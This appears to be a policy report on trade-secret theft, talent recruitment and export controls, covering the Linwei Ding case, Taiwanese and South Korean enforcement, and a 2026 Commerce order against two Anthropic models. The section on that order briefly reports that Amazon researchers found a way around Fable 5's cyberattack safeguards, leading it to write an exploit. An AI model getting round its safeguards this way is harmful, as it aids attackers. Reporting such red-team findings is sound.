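The facts mostly support the judge on timing. In the first three months, Ding uploaded 55 of the 105 documents at issue. Zhisuan did not exist then, ChatGPT had not been released, and Rongshu was still a privacy company. By February 2023, he and Rongshu's chairman were planning a supercomputer for training language models. The prosecutors' inference is therefore stronger for anything he copied after that, although the investors the two men approached were private funds.

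Prosecutors also charged Ding with possessing stolen secrets, but only for conduct up to 17 April 2023. Charging him with possessing the files until December might have closed the gap, but prosecutors would still have faced another objection from Chhabria's August order. Chhabria wrote that none of Ding's colleagues in China had shown any sign of working for the government, and that nothing indicated Ding planned to hand officials the secrets. By late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

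This objection is easier to dispute. Someone who sells a state-owned company a computing platform built from stolen designs both makes money and benefits the company. Chhabria had accepted in 2025 that an intent to provide services to government bodies could be enough. The government is appealing the acquittal. Because the jury had already convicted Ding, a successful appeal could restore the guilty verdict without a new trial.

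The case also revived a persistent complaint about the China Initiative. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. The same prosecutors' office had earlier charged Anthony Levandowski with 33 counts of theft for taking Google's self-driving car secrets, in a case involving the American company Uber. A theft charge against Ding was therefore not unusual, but the added espionage charges depended on the link to China.

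### What an employee may take to a new job

In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether an internal Google library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, "but knowledge is not" once someone has left the job.

He was partly right, since general skill is not a trade secret. But federal law defines a trade secret as information in any form, so a memorised secret is still protected. Ding could lawfully have taken his experience of finding faults in a large cluster to another company, but he could not have recited the confidential specifications of Google's chips there. Some knowledge is harder to classify, such as which designs Google tried and abandoned. It may be a trade secret, but an engineer could pass it on in conversation and leave no file for an investigator to find.

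The law also does little to stop people from changing jobs. Some employers use non-compete clauses, which forbid former staff to join or start a rival company. California, where Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are based, has refused to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees since 1872. Its courts also reject the argument that someone should be kept out of a job because they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets there. Under federal civil law, a judge may not block a new job merely because of what a person knows.

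Google could therefore not have stopped Ding from resigning in May 2022 and moving to Rongshu with everything he had learned. It could, and did, forbid him by contract to work for a rival while it still employed him, so his two secret posts were a breach of contract. They were not crimes in themselves, as lawyers on both sides agreed. Lora Krsulich, for the defence, told the jury that being a bad employee is not a crime. Boome said it was not a crime to leave Google for a start-up in China, or to want China to succeed.

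The export licensing rules for showing technology to foreign staff did not apply to Ding when he copied the files, because he had been a permanent resident since 2021.

This limit matters because the documents, like the written instructions for the TEA laser, may have been of little use without someone who already understood the system. Ding had worked on these systems for three years before he copied anything. If he had resigned without copying any files, a Chinese employer would still have gained that experience, and prosecutors would have had nothing to charge him with.

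### The Pangang case

Prosecutors have also struggled to win an espionage case in which the foreign state was plainly involved. In 2012 the Justice Department charged Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three of its subsidiaries with helping to steal DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. It was the first Economic Espionage Act case against a company owned by the Chinese government.

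*DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, by the American law firm Sidley, describes the allegations. Chinese officials made a DuPont production process a national priority in the early 1990s. They enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California, who recruited DuPont employees to steal it. Between 1998 and 2011, Liew signed contracts worth about $28 million with the Pangang companies, which used the stolen information to design production lines. A jury convicted him in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

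The companies were much harder to bring to trial. For years they argued that prosecutors had not validly delivered the summonses, and the district court repeatedly agreed. Those rulings helped prompt a change in the federal rules in 2016. The companies then claimed the immunity that protects foreign states from American courts, and lost on appeal in 2021 and again in 2025. Their trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later the Justice Department permanently dropped the charges without giving a reason. Sidley notes how hard it is to prove cross-border conduct from decades ago.

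Liew's contracts tied the theft to state-owned buyers, evidence of a kind that prosecutors lacked for the months when Ding was copying. Even so, they convicted Liew, the engineer in California, but not the companies in China. Delay would be even more damaging in AI, because a pigment process may stay useful for decades, while a design for linking chips may be obsolete long before then if the case takes 15 years to reach trial.

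### What the punishment deters

Prosecutors asked the judge to sentence Ding to nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). His lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit. Federal guidelines tie sentences for theft largely to financial loss, so such a low range suggests the judge did not accept that the loss was large. Judge Chhabria, who called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", went above the range because he thought a sentence without prison would not fit the offence or deter others.

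Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and spend two years under supervision after his release. Mint reports a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500. Immigration law can treat a theft conviction more severely if the sentence is a year or longer, so a sentence one day short of a year may help Ding if the government tries to deport him.

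Other engineers have received shorter and longer terms. Peter Kim got eight months for stealing secrets from the chip company Broadcom, although he had consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up, according to the Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Levandowski got 18 months after pleading guilty to one count, according to the department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, but President Trump later pardoned him. Gong, another engineer, stole trade secrets and had sought Chinese talent-programme money for chips he described as useful for missiles and radar. He received nearly four years, according to the Justice Department. The length of a sentence does not track how widely the secrets spread, since Kim used what he took and got less time than Ding, who apparently did not.

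Prison is only one of the consequences a well-paid engineer faces for stealing files. Ding's lawyers told the judge that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company, that Zhisuan was defunct, and that he might have to leave the United States. The case should therefore discourage people from copying files, especially since they can lawfully resign and take their experience with them. The deterrent is weaker because thieves may not be caught. Google's monitoring missed about a year of uploads, and Ding gave himself away by advertising his Google experience on a stage in Beijing, so someone who kept quiet might have escaped notice.

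Deportation could also undermine the purpose of the prosecution, because it would probably send Ding to China with his experience of Google's systems. That experience runs only to 2023 and becomes less useful each year.

The sanctions targeted people beyond the reach of American courts. On 19 October 2026 the State Department listed Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in, or benefiting from, a significant theft of trade secrets on or after 5 January 2023, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). That period excludes Ding's 2022 uploads, including the 55 documents he copied in the first three months.

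The department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law enacted in early 2023 to curb the theft of American trade secrets. The US government had first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Officials can impose sanctions without persuading a jury, and in this case they did so two months after the espionage verdicts were overturned.

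Sanctions on Zhisuan can have little effect if the company is defunct. MiraclePlus has much more to lose, because it has backed successful Chinese start-ups, including two that are considering listing in Hong Kong. It denied investing in Zhisuan and said the sanctions came without warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The denial may be compatible with the agreement Ding signed in November 2023, if no money changed hands before the FBI searched his home six weeks later. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response to the sanctions and said the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

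The listing gives Chinese investors a reason to ask founders whether they have brought files from a former employer. The reason is strongest for investors who hold dollars, use American banks or hope to attract foreign shareholders. A fund that raises and spends only yuan faces much less risk.

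## Recruitment bans and prosecutions in Taiwan and South Korea

In Taiwan, a Chinese company that recruits staff without the government's approval commits an offence even if nobody takes any files. By contrast, Rongshu broke no American law merely by offering a job to a Google engineer in California. South Korea punishes people who pass protected technology abroad, and it has begun to extend that liability to brokers who arrange job moves. Taiwan and South Korea both apply their rules to private companies, while the American ban on malign talent programmes covers them only through federal funding.

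### Taiwan's bar on unapproved Chinese companies

Taiwan's Cross-Strait Act, which governs dealings with mainland China, requires Chinese companies to get formal approval before doing business on the island, and the Taipei Times notes that this includes hiring. Taiwan prohibits Chinese investment in some parts of the chip supply chain, including design, and reviews it in others, such as packaging, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan investigates 17 Chinese firms for suspected poaching of high-tech talent*.

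A Chinese firm does not break the law simply by employing Taiwanese people (Taipei Times, 2022), and an engineer who resigns and takes a job in Shanghai normally commits no crime. The offence is operating in Taiwan without a permit, which firms often do behind a false identity. Prosecutors therefore need to show who controls an office and that it has no approval, which is much easier than proving that a secret left the country. American prosecutors in the China Initiative brought charges over grant forms for a similar reason, but the Taiwanese offence is at least about the recruiting itself.

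In May 2022 Taiwan's legislature raised the maximum prison term for operating without approval from one year to three, and the maximum fine to NT$15 million (about $500,000). It also added an offence to the National Security Act for stealing trade secrets in "core key technologies", meaning those whose leak would seriously damage national security, industrial competitiveness or the economy. The maximum penalty is 12 years in prison and a fine of NT$100 million. Resilience Media reports that under the older penalties some people thought they could make $1 million and serve only two years.

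Under the third change, Taiwan requires people who work on core key technologies with government funding above a set level to get official approval before they travel to China, both during the work and for three years after they leave it. The rule could stop the repeated visits through which much tacit knowledge passes, but it does not cover engineers whose employers take no public money, and it does not prevent video calls. China also restricts travel by some of its own AI researchers.

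### The enforcement record

The Investigation Bureau of Taiwan's Justice Ministry set up a task force on illegal Chinese companies in 2020. It has since completed 166 investigations into technology businesses suspected of hiding Chinese ties and 67 into China-related trade-secret theft, according to Gear Live (2026), which draws on reporting by the news site Rest of World. Rest of World found court judgments in 36 of the 166 cases, all of them convictions for operating without approval. Of these, 33 involved companies doing research and development or chip design. Taiwanese courts publish nothing until they reach a judgment, so 36 is a minimum, as Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership* notes.

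The government presented the heavier 2022 offence as a defence against the Chinese Communist Party, but the investigations that Resilience Media knew of concerned former employees of the chipmaker TSMC who were suspected of working for Japanese and American companies.

The raids have grown larger. In March 2022 the bureau's biggest operation up to then covered eight companies. In March 2026 agents searched 49 places and questioned 90 people about 11 companies. Between 13 July and 4 August 2026, 330 agents searched 64 places and questioned 114 people about 17 companies, including the chip designer Goke Microelectronics and the battery maker Zhuhai CosMX. Prosecutors released the suspects in the summer cases on bail, according to 聯合新聞網's *調查局偵辦17家中企來台挖角高科技人才 驚見軍事最終用戶貿易黑名單*.

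The number of cases has been steadier than the size of the raids. The 166 cases over six years average about 28 a year, and a bureau investigator told AFP in 2025 that there were "around 25 to 30" a year (Space Daily). Neither figure shows whether illegal recruitment has fallen, because the number of cases also depends on how many the bureau has staff to pursue. A bureau official told Reuters in 2022 that the known cases were "the tip of the iceberg" (Taipei Times). That may be true, but the bureau also has an interest in saying so because it wants more support.

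### Front companies and third countries

Investigators describe in some detail how Chinese companies disguised themselves. The allegations in this table come from the bureau or prosecutors, and courts may not have tested all of them.

| Company | Business | Alleged disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Huaqin | Consumer electronics | A Japanese national set up a company that passed as foreign-owned |
| Yangjie | Electronics | It bought a British Virgin Islands company that held shares in a Taiwanese one |
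| Jiangsu Aosheng | Carbon fibre | A Hong Kong resident invested through a Hong Kong company |
| Goke | Chip design | A Taiwanese citizen set up the local company |
| Hestia Power | Chips | Shell companies in third countries brought in money from a Chinese state fund |

Some of these companies reportedly resumed or continued recruiting in Taiwan after the authorities had acted against them. NOWnews' *中企挖角手法全揭露！假僑外資設點曝光 11間公司遭鎖定查緝* (2026) reports that Huaqin returned to Taiwan in another form after an earlier investigation. Shenzhen Tongrui, which makes display chips, allegedly opened a new unapproved office after a 2025 case. CosMX allegedly went on recruiting after the economics ministry withdrew the permit for its Taiwan office.

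It is harder to tell whether the law caused companies to move to third countries. They would have had reason to hide before 2022, since the approval rule is older than the higher penalties. The Decoder's *China actively targeting Taiwan's chip talent and technology, security report says* (2026) reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau, its main intelligence agency, said in 2026 that China was recruiting through indirect channels. This fits the table, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

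Raids also reveal little about remote work, because agents find companies through offices, local staff and ownership records. An engineer who works from home for an employer in Shenzhen might leave only a bank transfer as evidence. If companies switched from offices to remote contracts, the number of raids could fall while recruitment stayed the same.

Naura, a Beijing maker of chip equipment that Taiwanese prosecutors named in 2024, said that it had set up its Taiwan office lawfully and that "there is no poaching", according to the Taipei Times. Such disputes depend largely on how poaching is defined, since recruiting an engineer with a high salary is normal competition if the employer has a permit. Prosecutors also alleged that the local head of GigaDevice, another chip company, recruited more than 20 professionals to move to the mainland (Winston & Strawn). The same recruitment might have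 been legal if GigaDevice had done it from an office in China.

### The KAIST professor

South Korea's best-known case about a Chinese talent programme concerned Lee, whom the courts identified only by his surname. He had taught electrical engineering since 1997 at KAIST, one of the country's leading science universities. In 2017 he became a head of KAIST's joint teaching programme with Chongqing University of Technology, and China selected him for its Thousand Talents programme. Joo reported in *Helpless Against Technology Leaks* that his department's newsletter announced the selection.

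Lee was prosecuted over 72 files that he put into a shared online folder between November 2017 and February 2020. KAIST researchers used the folder, and more than 30 professors and researchers from the Chongqing university could also open it, according to Asia Economy's *Supreme Court Confirms 2-Year Prison Sentence for KAIST Professor*. The files held experimental data, simulation results and summaries, some of them about lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light and helps self-driving cars detect their surroundings.

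The terms of Lee's Chinese post resembled those of the 2016 part-time contract that the US National Science Foundation published. He agreed to transfer the rights to nine patents and three papers to the Chongqing university in return for 23.8 million yuan (about $3.3 million) in research money, expenses and salary, according to Education Roadmap's *Professor Jailed For Leaking Sensitive Technology To China*, a reprint of a University World News article. He did not tell KAIST about the income, and he refused to give the court his contract.

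Prosecutors charged him under separate laws against leaking industrial technology and trade secrets. They also charged him with breach of trust, fraud and obstruction of business over the joint centre's money and the false documents he had given KAIST.

| Court | Date | Decision | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial court | August 2021 | Guilty of the leak; not guilty of fraud or obstruction | Two years, suspended for three |
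| Appeal court | February 2024 | Guilty of obstruction as well | Two years in prison |
| Supreme Court | 30 May 2024 | Dismissed his appeal | Two years in prison |

Lee argued that the files contained basic research that nobody had commercialised, and that they concerned LiFi, which sends data by light, rather than lidar. All three courts rejected his defence. The appeal court held that lidar was valuable enough to protect and noted that the government had named it a national core technology in January 2018, about two months after the uploads began.

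The trial and appeal courts disagreed mainly about how much Lee had personally gained. The trial judges suspended his sentence because they thought the amount was small. The appeal judges put his earnings from China at 1.5 billion won (about $1 million) and objected that he had tried to justify his conduct, according to The Korea Times' *KAIST accused of leniency to professor who leaked LIDAR tech to China* (2024).

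Unlike in the American cases against Lieber and Ding, there was evidence in this case that people in China received the material and used it. The trial court found that the files had led to a "rapid increase" in the Chinese researchers' knowledge. Students in Chongqing used the data in their own research and published the results, according to Asia Economy's *K-Technology Leak, KAIST Professor... Disciplinary Action Still Unheard of After 4 Years*. This evidence does not show that a Chinese carmaker gained a working sensor.

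The intelligence service and prosecutors did not act against Lee until 2020, although someone had complained to the government about him by 2019. KAIST did not question his conduct in 2019. It suspended him after the authorities acted, but had still not dismissed him in May 2024. A professor who asked not to be named told Joo that universities pay little attention to security because they exist to share research. Sharing a folder was an ordinary way for someone like Lee to run a joint project, and that openness made the leak easy.

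### South Korea's changing laws

The industrial technology law applies to private companies as well as universities. Since 2025 the government and the National Assembly have tightened it and two other laws.

| Law | Main change | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial technology law | Maximum fine for leaking a national core technology abroad rises from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won (about $4.4 million); damages of up to five times the loss, instead of three | 22 July 2025 |
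| Criminal Act | Espionage covers spying for any foreign country or "equivalent organisation", with a minimum of three years in prison | 13 September 2026 |
| Unfair competition law | Introducing people to, arranging or enticing trade-secret theft becomes an offence | Six months after promulgation; passed 20 August 2026 |

The 2025 changes also made intent easier to prove. Prosecutors now need to show only that a defendant knew the technology would be used abroad, whereas before they had to show that the defendant aimed for this, according to Financial News and Chambers.

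South Korea's expanded espionage law ended a 1953 rule that covered spying only for an enemy state, which in practice meant North Korea. The intelligence service welcomed the change as a way to protect chips, displays, batteries and AI, according to *South Korea’s expanded espionage law takes effect* in The Straits Times. However, the offence applies only to state secrets, and a company's training recipe might not qualify. *Beyond North Korea, Seoul’s spy law targets tech theft* (Moon, 2026) describes the law as a new route for serious foreign-linked cases.

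The change aimed at brokers matters most for recruitment. Kang Dong-hee (2026), a lawyer at the Korean firm Hwawoo, explains that prosecutors could previously punish those who leaked or received a secret but found it hard to prosecute the broker who arranged the move. The new offence still depends on trade-secret theft, so a headhunter who finds a Korean engineer a job abroad without any secrets being involved should not be covered.

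A South Korean bill proposed in August 2026 would go further, allowing life imprisonment for industrial spies and fines of up to 10 billion won (이데일리, *산업스파이 '안보사범'으로 처벌한다…최대 무기징역·벌금 100억원*, 2026). In October the industry ministry announced plans for its own investigators and for penalties that take account of what the victim spent on development (ETNews, 2026).

Seo Young-kyo, who chairs the National Assembly's judiciary committee, supports the bill. She told Segye Ilbo (2026) that investigators at the patent office had sent 1,310 suspected industrial spies to prosecutors and that none had received six months or more in prison. That does not hold for all South Korean leak cases. Lee was sentenced to two years. A Samsung researcher who took memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT was sentenced to seven years, according to Emirates 24/7's *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking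 chip technology to Chinese firm*. An SK hynix employee who printed and photographed files to help him get a job at a Chinese company was sentenced to 18 months (Asia Economy's *Former SK hynix Employee Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months*).

South Korean police found 33 cases of technology going abroad in 2025, up from 27 the year before, and 18 of the 33 went to China, according to the broadcaster SBS (2026). More police work could explain the rise, and the heavier fines applied for only half of the year. SBS also reports that leaks now happen through job changes, investments and new companies as well as copied files, much as they do in Taiwan.

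### Employers who object

South Korean employers mostly want protection from leaks, but some fear that their own staff will be prosecuted under the new espionage offence. Arms exporters, who regularly share technical information with foreign buyers, told Korea JoongAng Daily (*Korea's espionage law revision closes one loophole, but opens another*) that they could not tell which contracts and data counted as national secrets, or when a customer counted as an "equivalent organisation". One industry source feared that guilty people might escape while others "end up mired in legal disputes".

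The wording of the new offence leaves it unclear whether leaks to a foreign company are covered. Korea JoongAng Daily says they are, but SBS reports that lawyers may disagree. This matters for AI because a private company such as ByteDance or Tencent is a more likely employer than a ministry. Until courts decide, cautious firms may refuse harmless collaborations while prosecutors continue to rely on the industrial technology law for serious cases.

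### From chip factories to AI models

The Next Web's *Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese firms for poaching its chip talent* notes that a veteran process engineer knows details of a production line that never appear in a patent and that rivals take years to reconstruct. But the engineer can use those details only where someone has built a similar line. According to SBS, a Samsung researcher copied key process information by hand before joining CXMT. Investigators say CXMT also obtained SK hynix technology from an equipment supplier in return for buying the supplier's machines. CXMT began mass production of an advanced type of memory chip in 2023. The leaks probably helped, but the company also needed factories and equipment, which governments can restrict separately.

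An engineer who knows how to train models can use that skill wherever an employer has enough AI chips or can rent them over the internet. Limits on AI chips therefore partly restrict where the skill can be used, as limits on factory equipment do for memory-chip skills, but rented computing is easier to reach from abroad than a production line. A company can also hire the engineer without opening an office nearby, which makes raids on premises less useful.

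Chip design is a closer comparison to AI research than chip manufacturing is, because designers work mainly with computers and software. Nearly all the convictions that Rest of World found in Taiwan involved research or design. The investigations have also included AI companies. Prosecutors named Emotibot, a Shanghai maker of conversational AI software, in the 2024 cases. *Prosecutors probe China talent poaching* (Liao, Weng and Pan, 2026) reports that the March 2026 targets included Aqrose Technology and that the companies were recruiting AI and visual inspection staff as well as chip designers.

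Lists of protected technologies would work badly for frontier AI research. A South Korean trial court held that a Korea Aerospace University professor's wind-turbine technology fell outside the industrial technology law because the ministry had not listed it. He had taken about 600 gigabytes of files from a state laboratory and still received a suspended one-year sentence, which the Supreme Court upheld, according to 한국법률일보, a Korean legal newspaper. Officials can list a turbine blade or a lidar sensor because the technology changes slowly, but an AI training method may be public or obsolete before a committee agrees how to describe it.

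Under Taiwan's permit rule, prosecutors do not have to define a trade secret. Chinese companies have hired scientists who feared joining a talent programme to work in their overseas operations, and the same rule in the United States would close that route. It would also bar many ordinary hires by companies that operate openly, and researchers could still accept the same job in China.

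## Deemed exports and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

American export law applies to private AI companies whether or not they take federal research money. Showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague counts as an export to that colleague's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A company can therefore break the law even if no files leave the building. For decades the rule mattered mainly to chip makers, aerospace companies and universities. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied an unusually broad form of it to two Anthropic models and the company's foreign staff.

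### Which releases need a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rule. An employer first has to find out whether the information is controlled. The bureau's *Deemed Export FAQs* define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Most licence requirements depend on the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of item or technology a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The rule also covers source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that a computer runs.

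An engineer can release technology in a conversation or by letting someone look at a machine, so the rule covers unwritten know-how. BIS defends the rule by arguing that working side by side is the most effective way to pass on design know-how.

The employer then has to check the colleague's status. Students, tourists and employees on work visas are foreign persons, but permanent residents (green-card holders), refugees and people with asylum are not. BIS goes by a foreign person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it treats an Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of Britain as British.

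A company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to that person's country. In practice the rule affects Chinese staff most. Khawam and Schnabel point out in their Just Security essay on vetting foreign AI staff that companies may release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but that no comparable exception exists for Chinese nationals.

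The deemed export rule did not cover Linwei Ding when he copied Google's files because he was a permanent resident, though he would still have needed a licence to send controlled chip designs to China, as any American citizen would. Once a Chinese engineer gets a green card, an employer no longer needs a licence to show them controlled technology, even though their contacts and knowledge have not changed.

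BIS does not regulate hiring. A company may employ someone who used to work for an organisation on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face special restrictions, and needs a licence only to share technology that is controlled for that person's country. But if the person is on sabbatical from the listed organisation, BIS treats any release of technology to that person as a release to the organisation, and the company needs a licence even for technology that it could otherwise share freely. By the same reasoning, the rule should be much stricter for a foreign visitor who keeps a part-time post at a listed Chinese university than for one who has resigned from it.

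### Applying for a licence

The employer applies for the export license, and each application may name only one foreign person. Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), the employer sends copies of the person's passport, visa and work permit with a letter of explanation. The letter identifies the technology by its code and describes where the person will see it, what the job involves and what the company expects to gain.

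The letter comes with a detailed CV that lists every degree, job and publication and any military service, compulsory or not. The employer must explain any gaps. Licensing officers use the CV to judge whether the person might divert the technology to someone else. BIS's policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the conditions BIS sets.

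Those conditions continue for as long as the person needs the licence. The employee signs a statement promising not to pass on the technology without any required authorisation. Once a year, the employer reports any change in the employee's visa or job. If the employee has left, the employer tells BIS the reason, if known, and whether the person has gone to work abroad. The reports end when the employee leaves or obtains a green card.

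A licence thus limits what people may see in their current job but does not stop them from taking another. Once they leave, only the signed promise and trade-secret law limit what they may tell a new employer.

### Technology control plans

Applicants also submit a technology control plan, which sets out who may see controlled technology and under what safeguards. BIS looks for physical security, information security, staff screening, training, regular self-evaluation and commitment from management. At a chip factory, the plan might keep unlicensed staff out of a certain room and restrict the folders they can open. While an application is pending, the employer has to keep the person it covers away from the controlled work.

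AI laboratories need records beyond the access logs used elsewhere, which show who opened a stored file. An unreleased AI model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored, for example when an employee tests whether the model could help someone build a chemical weapon. Khawam and Schnabel therefore recommend that laboratories log what staff type into internal models and what the models return. The logs would discourage misuse and help a company report its own violations.

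### What publication leaves to control

Published information falls outside the regulations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), publishing includes submitting work to the organisers of an open conference. The regulations also exclude technology or software that arises during, or results from, fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily share widely, and for which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions on publication. A Chinese doctoral student at an American university can therefore help invent a training method without a licence. The exclusion does not cover controlled technology that the student receives to do the research.

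Companies lose the exclusion when they decide to keep a result to themselves. A laboratory's data mixtures, cluster software and records of failed runs then become subject to the regulations, although they would have been exempt if the laboratory had intended to publish them.

Most technology subject to the regulations needs a licence only if it matches an entry on the control list. The list covers advanced AI chips and associated technology, so parts of cluster engineering may qualify. BIS's one entry for AI models, ECCN 4E091, covered their weights but not their training methods. A laboratory can therefore probably explain its training recipe to a Chinese engineer on a work visa without a licence. This is the largest gap in the deemed-export rule for frontier AI, because a rival can use a recipe for every later model.

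### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The government uses these letters to notify a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and it need not publish them. Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that this included its own foreign employees. According to the law firm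 HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

An ordinary deemed-export rule depends on the country. This order put a British engineer at Anthropic in the same position as a Chinese one.

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials reportedly feared that the models could help foreign spies. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. None of the published reasons involved recruitment or leaks by foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff lost access because the order defined its targets by nationality.

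Anthropic disputed the danger. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's technique led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and every model tested could write the exploit. Anthropic was testing its own product, however, and the administration believed the company had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning. If the results are correct, the order did not deny China any capability that the reported bypass would have provided.

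Other agencies did not review the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no such review was necessary, S&P Global (2026) reported.

### The exemption and the lifting of the controls

On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence for Anthropic's foreign employees, or for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff still needed a licence for Fable 5 but not for Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

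On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), lifted the licence requirement for both deemed and ordinary exports.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Open to the public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Off for all customers; licence needed for any foreign person | The same |
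| 26 to 30 June | No change | No licence needed for approved organisations, their foreign staff or Anthropic's |
| From 30 June | No licence needed; public access returned on 1 July | No licence needed; Anthropic still chose who could use it |

The licence requirement for Mythos had ended by the time the National Law Review wrote in July that the model remained limited to approved American institutions. The article was right about who could use the model, but it and some other later accounts give the impression that the government was still restricting it. The remaining limit was Anthropic's own release policy, which the company had agreed to discuss with the government. Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the public. It restored access for the American organisations that the government had approved on 26 June, and was still coordinating with officials on doing the same for the other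 Glasswing partners, some of them abroad.

To get this result, Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also increased the number of harmless requests rejected. It also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

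The order probably prevented very little transfer of know-how. Anthropic's foreign staff still remembered what they had learned while building the models, and they could keep using the older ones. Nobody could distil the two new models while they were switched off, but they were off for less than three weeks.

The order may have done harm that is harder to measure. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, immediately predicted that it would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The restriction on staff ended before many people could have acted on it. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. In June the company had to cut off everyone because it could not tell who was foreign. With such data, it could apply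 a future order to foreigners alone.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The legal basis for the order was weak, at least as it applied to customers. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS took the view, in advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends text and gets text back, and never sees the model's weights or code. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

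Lutnick relied partly on a military intelligence provision tied to certain countries, including China and Russia, but used it to require licences for the whole world. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

The government's best reply is that a rival could train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a technique called distillation, so access to the answers gives away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this by analogy with object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though engineers can laboriously turn it back into source code. The analogy is imperfect, because developers already distil on a large scale, and doing so may save them far more effort than reverse-engineering a program would.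 Still, the government's argument works only if the law treats a long series of answers as a release of technology, and BIS has never said in a published rule that it does.

Anthropic's own staff are in a different position. Some of them work directly with the weights, and Harvard Law Review accepts that such access is probably a release. The order therefore had a stronger legal basis for a few employees, about whom the government had raised no particular concern, than for the many customers it was mainly aimed at.

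### The end of the rule on weights

The United States once had a published rule on model weights, ECCN 4E091, which was part of the AI Diffusion Rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It covered closed models, meaning those whose developers do not release the weights, if training had taken more than 10^26 computational operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Exporters needed a licence for every country, and outside a short list of allies they could expect a refusal. A companion provision extended the control to weights trained abroad on American chips.

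The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Officials issued only a press release and an instruction, and the text stayed in the regulations, although Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded from that date. When the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic a year later, its regulations still contained a control on model weights, but it relied on other provisions.

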